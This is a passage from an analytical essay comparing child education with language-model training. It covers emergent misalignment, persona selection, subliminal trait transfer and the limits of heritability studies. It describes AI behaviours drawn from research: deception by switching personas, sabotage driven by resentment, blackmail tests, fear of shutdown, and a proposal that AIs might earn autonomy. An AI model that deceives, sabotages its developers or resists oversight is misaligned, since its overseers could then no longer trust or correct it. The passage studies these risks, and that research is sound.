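The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. If a model has only three weights and a training example has the gradient (3, 4, 0), the product of that gradient with itself is 25. A new situation with the gradient (3, 0, 4) gives a product of 9, so it gets 36% of the improvement. One with (0, 0, 5) gives 0 and doesn't improve, and one with (−3, 0, 4) gives −9 and gets worse. The shared elements are the weights that both situations depend on, and two situations can share many of these even if they look nothing alike to a person.

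This version of Thorndike and Woodworth's theory is true of models almost by definition, at least for small training steps. It therefore restates the statistical account without adding a new prediction from education. It also doesn't explain why some lessons change weights that affect nearly everything a model does while others don't.

*Character training side effects* summarises a hypothesis from Anna Soligo and colleagues that training can more easily make a model malicious in general than make it malicious in one task and keep it good everywhere else. A single change to the assistant's persona would account for all the insecure code, whereas the narrow solution would also have to separate code from everything else. People face less of this pressure to generalise, since a child who cheats in one class already has years of separate habits from other places.

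The same idea could explain why training on good conduct often has narrow effects. Training a model on plain refusals like those it already tends to write would do little to change its persona. Jagadeesh and colleagues' conversations required more than the model usually managed. Its average score on new conversations of the same kind was 0.41 after ordinary training and 0.61 after the rewards for beneficial traits, so there was much room for improvement, and a general change in persona could produce it. If this explanation is right, training carries over widely when the behavior it teaches differs from what the model already tends to do and a single change of persona would account for all of it. This fits most of the results in the table, but the explanation was proposed after those results were known.

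A fair test would require predictions made before training. Researchers could take twenty possible sets of lessons, measure how strongly each set's gradients overlap with those of tests that don't resemble the lessons, and use the results to predict which sets' effects will spread furthest. Independent judges could make rival predictions by reading the lessons and rating how much each set reveals about the assistant's character. If the judges' predictions proved more accurate after training, the idea of general traits would have given developers information that the gradient measurements did not.

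So far, the health experiment is the closest thing to a test of character as a prediction. It had good comparison conditions, and the plain statistical account gave little reason to expect health conversations to reduce cheating in code. But the hypothesis came from research on emergent misalignment and personas, and the evidence from children also gave little reason to expect this effect. A general trait of good conduct may describe some trained models better than it describes the pupils for whom teachers proposed it.

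## How a language model differs from a human learner

The comparisons so far have treated a child and a model as roughly the same kind of learner. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known objection to this in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, published in 2008, before today's language models existed. The title refers to a television story in which a ship's captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries a lever off its bridge and takes it home, and his own ship can then pass through asteroids too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thought that people who hoped to raise a kind AI in a loving family were making the same mistake as the captain.

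### The lever and the machinery

Yudkowsky argues from the premise that upbringing works on children through machinery they inherit. An animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather needs more complex genes than one with a thick coat all year, because it also has to sense the cold and connect that signal to the coat. Someone who saw only the coat appear might think the weather alone caused it. He thinks culture also depends on inherited machinery, which is why a fish can't be raised as a Mormon. Children don't always copy what they are given, and those who grow up among adults speaking a jumble of half-languages turn it into a creole with a full grammar. Soviet posters and indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers because no known childhood brings out that response in humans.

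Yudkowsky's next premise is that an AI lacks the human tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred unless someone builds it in. Natural selection took millions of years to shape that tendency in humans, and he doubted that programmers would write, line by line, the code that makes an AI resent them when it feels deprived. He also thought it would be easier to program an AI to be kind whatever happened than to program one that became kind only if people raised it well. He concluded that kind treatment alone will not make an AI kind, since an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would keep that goal however lovingly people raised it.

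In the discussion under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that conclusion but asked whether a grown AI would still depend on the environment that raised it. His question doesn't dispute either premise, but it is a reminder that upbringing can make a difference even if it isn't enough. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that this dependence would itself come from how someone had programmed the young AI.

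Other replies dispute the premise about inheritance. One commenter pointed out that general abilities can need less machinery than special ones. A program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13, so a general learner might absorb a culture without separate machinery for each part of it. *The heritability of human values* lists and criticises a series of essays that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, including "Human values & biases are not accessible to the genome". The idea is that each brain forms its own concept of honesty as it learns, so genes can't easily refer to it. Genes can supply simple rewards, and the child has to learn values from there.

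The critics' main evidence is that people's values are partly heritable. But Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that people could inherit differences in what they find rewarding and still learn their goals and preferences from scratch.

A language model can act sullen without anyone programming it to, because a program that predicts human writing has to predict what resentful people write next. For language models, this is the most important reply to Yudkowsky, who thought nobody would bother to program a sullen machine. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon and then seems to reason worse. Its developers are unlikely to have rewarded that on purpose.

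Two studies of models' internal activity suggest that such responses form early. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could read the emotion in a text from a model's internal activity equally well before and after the model was trained as an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is about persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Pushing the activity along one makes the model show more of that trait. Directions that the researchers extracted early in pretraining still had this effect on the finished assistant.

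This weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't overturn his conclusion. A model that has learned how people respond to kindness may well write warmer answers to a kind user, but it won't necessarily respond to its own training in the same way. However affectionately a developer talks about a model, it will learn to flatter if the developer rewards flattery. Children turn a jumble of half-languages into a creole, but we would expect a model trained on the same jumble to learn mainly to produce more of it.

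### How much do families explain?

Yudkowsky also held that culture shapes children less than many academics once believed. Studies of twins and adopted children give him some support. They divide the differences between people into three parts: *A* for genes, *C* for the environment that children in one family share, and *E* for everything else, including luck and errors of measurement. Identical twins share all their genes and a home, so the correlation between them should be *A* + *C*. Fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so theirs should be *A*/2 + *C*. Solving the two equations gives:

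A = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

C = 2r_fraternal − r_identical

Plomin (2023), in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, cites a 1963 review in which the average correlation for IQ was 0.87 between identical twins and 0.53 between fraternal twins. These correlations imply that genes account for 68% of the variation in IQ, the shared home for 19% and everything else for 13%. *Missing compared to what?* describes a 2015 analysis of almost 18,000 traits, in which genes accounted for an average of 49% of the variation and the shared environment for 17%.

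The home's influence also seems to fade with age. In seven small studies, the IQs of unrelated people adopted into the same family had an average correlation of 0.25, but most of them were still children. In a 1978 study of 100 such pairs aged 16 to 22, the correlation was −0.03.

Values show a similar pattern. In a study of 399 pairs of twins aged seven to eleven and their parents, researchers attributed the likeness between parents' and children's values mainly to shared genes (abstract in the blog post *All in the genes dba All in the family*, 2017). *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of twin studies of values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal ones on most values. However, *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* reports that parents do pass on right-wing authoritarianism through the environment. Byrnes's longer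 essay, *Heritability*, lists religious affiliation and choice of political party as further exceptions.

These figures describe differences within a population, not the causes of what its members have in common, so they can't show that teaching values doesn't work. Genes are the reason people have two arms, but the heritability of the number of arms is low because most of the differences come from accidents. Likewise, if every family taught its children not to steal, and this teaching were the only reason they didn't, the shared environment would explain almost none of the remaining differences in stealing.

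The figures are also of little use for judging teaching that is rare or new. Growing up together does very little to make siblings alike in mental health, but Plomin (2024) warns in *Nonshared environment* that such research describes "what is" and can't predict "what could be". *Heritability* suggests that an exceptionally skilled therapist who adopts a child might give him lasting control over his moods. Too few children have such a parent for a twin study to detect the effect.

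Even a useful lesson can explain very little of the variation between people. Suppose half of all families adopt a programme that improves children's conduct by 0.20 standard deviations, about what the classroom trials found for disruptive behaviour. The programme's share of the variance is then:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.01

That is only 1%, although half the children behave better because of it.

Developers have much more control than parents over what the learner finds rewarding, so it would be a further mistake to apply the pessimism about parents' influence to models. Byrnes imagines a child who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts 3,000 times a day, while his parents praise him a few times a day and often for the wrong thing. A developer, by contrast, decides the score of every answer in training. Children also keep learning from friends, colleagues and partners after they leave home, which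 may be why their parents' influence fades. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so ordinary use should not make the effects of its training fade in the same way.

### Who is the pupil?

A teacher knows who is answering when a pupil responds to a question, but with a language model it is less clear what has done the learning. It could be the network or the assistant, which is only one of the personas the network can portray. In what they call the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author, and training after pretraining to developing one character, the assistant, in more detail. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement for the public, describes the assistant of a newly pretrained model as "pure roleplay" and says that the basic picture stays the same after further training.

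On this view, training on an answer makes the assistant more like a character who would give it. Marks and colleagues mention a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. A writer who used those names would probably have lived in the nineteenth century. The assistant also sometimes describes itself as human. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

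*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this in a more controlled way. The researchers trained models on stories about pairs of characters who behaved in opposite ways in response to a trigger. They then triggered the assistant, for instance by asking it a question and forbidding it to recommend a certain thing, and it behaved like whichever character was more like an assistant. The effect was weaker when the trigger came in the first message than in longer conversations. It also appeared when the researchers gave the model a different persona to play. Bandura likewise thought that children more readily copy people who resemble them, so this is one of the closer matches between a theory of human learning and an experiment on models.

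The persona view also helps explain why the model that Kutasov and colleagues tested misbehaved more under names other than Claude, and why models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Some of what they had learned apparently belonged to a character called Claude rather than to the whole network. A school doesn't need to check whether an honest pupil stays honest under another name, but developers should repeat safety tests with other names and with no name at all.

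Minder and colleagues worry about where the assistant's character comes from. If later training assembles that character from fragments of many people's writing, the assistant's values could be a mixture that nobody intended. A child also picks up habits from many people, but has one continuous life in which to notice that they conflict.

It is unsettled how much of a model's behaviour the assistant's character explains. On one extreme view, the network has goals of its own and the assistant is a mask. On the other, the network has no goals and runs the assistant as an operating system runs a program. Marks and colleagues report a relevant experiment. A user says that a coin toss will decide Claude's task. Heads means a probability problem, which Claude prefers, and tails means a plan for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the user gives the result, and the model continues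 it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model it was built from usually gave the two results about equal chances.

The model was writing the user's words here, so what looks like the assistant's preference had affected text outside the assistant's part. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles where the preference comes from. The network might have preferences itself, or the assistant's traits might simply carry over into everything the network writes.

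They also describe how a system could deceive people without a dishonest character. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth as far as he knew, and a developer who interviewed either character about honesty would find nothing wrong. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* argues more generally that the effect of any alignment method depends on how much of the model's behaviour its persona explains.

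### A taste for cats, taught with numbers

A human teacher can usually judge a lesson by reading it, but reading a language model's training data may not reveal what the model will learn from it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest without the instruction about cats. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and generally found it only when the teacher and the student had the same starting model.

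A model with two weights shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose its answers about numbers depend on the sum of the two weights, and its preference for cats depends only on the second. Raising the second weight by 1 creates the teacher and also shifts its answers about numbers by 1. A student that starts with the original weights then trains to match those answers. The most direct way to raise the sum by 1 is to raise each weight by 0.5, so the student gains half of the teacher's added preference for cats. If the model used separate weights for numbers and cats, the same training would not change its preference for cats.

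No theory of classroom teaching predicts that a language model trained on another model's random numbers can come to share its favourite animal. A teacher's enthusiasm can show in her voice, but a pupil who copies out her random digits doesn't pick up her taste in animals. A loose version of the statistical account doesn't predict it either, since a list of numbers isn't like a question about pets. Only the exact version, which concerns the weights that two situations share, predicts this result.

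The effect is also fragile, at least in small open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Traits transferred best when the addition was medium-sized, and did not transfer when the researchers trained all the weights. The opening instructions also mattered greatly. In one experiment, the trait was a love of wolves, and the original model mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The table gives the results for one size of addition.

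| Model named in the instructions during training | Model named in the instructions during the test | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | No instructions | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

The student was always a Qwen model, so it learned the trait best when its instructions called it by the wrong name. Nief and colleagues removed most of the effect by switching off the addition only at the word "Qwen". These results make accidental transmission less worrying for developers who train all of a model's weights. They don't fully explain Cloud and colleagues' results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

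Developers often meet the condition about starting points without trying. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice on ethical dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues then used to train Claude Sonnet 4. The content of the advice explains its success more simply than a hidden signal would. But a developer who wants to be sure that training text teaches only what it appears to teach should examine the model that wrote it, or have a model from another family write it.

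### Copies, and what a child needs

Plomin describes an experiment with Amazon mollies, fish that reproduce by cloning themselves. Researchers raised genetically identical fish alone in identical tanks. The fish already swam at different speeds on their first day, and those differences predicted their speeds ten weeks later. Copies of a language model, by contrast, have exactly the same weights. Researchers can therefore teach one copy honesty with reasons and another without them, then compare the results. Schools can't run this experiment because they can't teach the same student twice from the same starting point.

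Parents have good reason to fear that a harsh year will have a lasting effect on their child. A developer can be less cautious because they can delete the result of a bad training run and return to a saved copy, as long as someone notices the problem before release.

After release, copying becomes a disadvantage. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt. About ten will be corrupt, and their honest colleagues may catch them. Now suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of a model, and there is a 1% chance that training has made the model corrupt. The expected number of corrupt clerks is still ten, but either none or all 1,000 will be corrupt, and if all are, there will be no honest colleague to report them. Someone who thought of the copies as a class of pupils would miss this risk.

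A model's training data also contains few precedents for its situation. Marks and colleagues point out that hardly any fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off, work alongside many copies of themselves, or manage without lasting memories. A model that draws on human characters may also pick up their fear of death, although a shutdown that preserves its weights is not much like dying. Marks and colleagues recommend writing new characters for models to draw on, and they see Anthropic's constitution as partly serving this purpose.

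Children need food, sleep and affection, and severe neglect can harm them for life. A network needs none of these to learn, so a gentle tone in its training text doesn't serve the purpose that affection serves for a child. Marks and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating the assistant roughly as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. If the network has learned that people resent mistreatment, it may write the assistant as a character who resents its developers and sabotages their work. They also think it plausible, though highly uncertain, that AIs have moral status, which would be a separate reason to treat the assistant well. The argument about resentment doesn't depend on the network having a child's needs. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with documents that describe its developers as considerate for one copy and as exploitative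 for the other.

### Learning in the weights and in conversation

A pupil who follows an instruction usually remembers having followed it. A language model can learn in two much more separate ways. Training changes its weights and so affects every later conversation. Text in a conversation affects what the model writes next but does not change the weights.

A language model can learn a lot within a conversation. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic got a pretrained model to act as a helpful assistant by showing it fourteen example conversations before the user's question. This didn't change the model's weights, so without the examples it would have gone back to continuing text.

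A language model can learn a behaviour through changes to its weights without seeing any examples of it. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but included no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Learning in conversation is like the reader's suspicion of malice rising from 1% to 96% after two flaws in an assistant's code, then starting again at 1% with the next assistant. Training is more like changing the 1% starting point. Some researchers go further and treat all fine-tuning as lasting evidence about which character is speaking. Marks and colleagues support this view with work by Runjin Chen and others, who found that instructions and training change traits such as sycophancy through the same persona vectors.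 But Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version of the view too strong, because a few features inside finished models seem to be new.

Learning within a conversation and learning through training can also have opposite effects. An instruction to be malicious makes a model behave worse in a conversation, but inoculation prompting uses the same instruction during training to make the model behave better afterwards. So developers can't assume that whatever improves a model's answers in a conversation would also make good training material.

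When a user corrects a chatbot, it may apologize and promise to do better. The user can mistake this for learning, because it would be a sign of learning in a pupil, but the promise doesn't change the model's weights. Some products save notes and insert them into later conversations, but the model has to read the note each time and will act as before if it is missing.

### Should developers keep the language of education?

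Critics of describing AI in human terms mostly worry about the effect on the public. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, argues that most adults know they aren't talking to a person, but that human wording still leads them to see a chatbot as more than a probabilistic model. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* gives the example of Google's Gemini telling someone that its training had included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. An author accused of plagiarism who said this would be making an important admission, because people generally know which books they have read. Gemini probably had no such knowledge of its training. For the same reason, asking a model what it learned from a lesson is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour.

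Describing training as upbringing also implies that supervision should gradually end, as it does when good parents let go of their growing children. Stinson takes this idea further than most, suggesting that AIs which have had a good upbringing and rich experience of the world might deserve to make their own decisions when they reach their teens. Her proposal depends on AIs quite unlike today's chatbots. Calling a language model a "teenager" would suggest that its supervision should soon end, but the only good evidence for that would be the model's conduct.

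Plain technical language can mislead people as well. Someone who believes that a model only predicts text may not think to check whether it will blackmail an engineer. Marks and colleagues argue that it can be wrong to attribute goals to the network but still useful to attribute them to the assistant, much as readers discuss what a character in a novel wants. *Whether, Not Which* offers some support from psychology. It used clinical expertise to write emotional passages without emotion words, and found that models process whether a text is emotional separately from which emotion it expresses, a distinction that standard methods had missed.

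A sensible compromise is to use teaching terms loosely for what developers do and strictly for what happens in the model. Calling a sequence of training data a curriculum assumes little about the model, but anyone who writes that a model now understands why blackmail is wrong should be able to name a test that the model would fail without that understanding.

Marks and colleagues describe a case where thinking like a teacher leads to a definite recommendation. A company wants its assistant to keep certain instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say that it doesn't know of any instructions, or that it has some but can't share them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. They don't report an experiment testing this. One could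 train three copies of a model on the same conversations: one to deny having instructions, one to decline to share them, and one with no confidential instructions. If the first copy later hid its mistakes more often than the second, that would suggest that thinking like a teacher was useful here.
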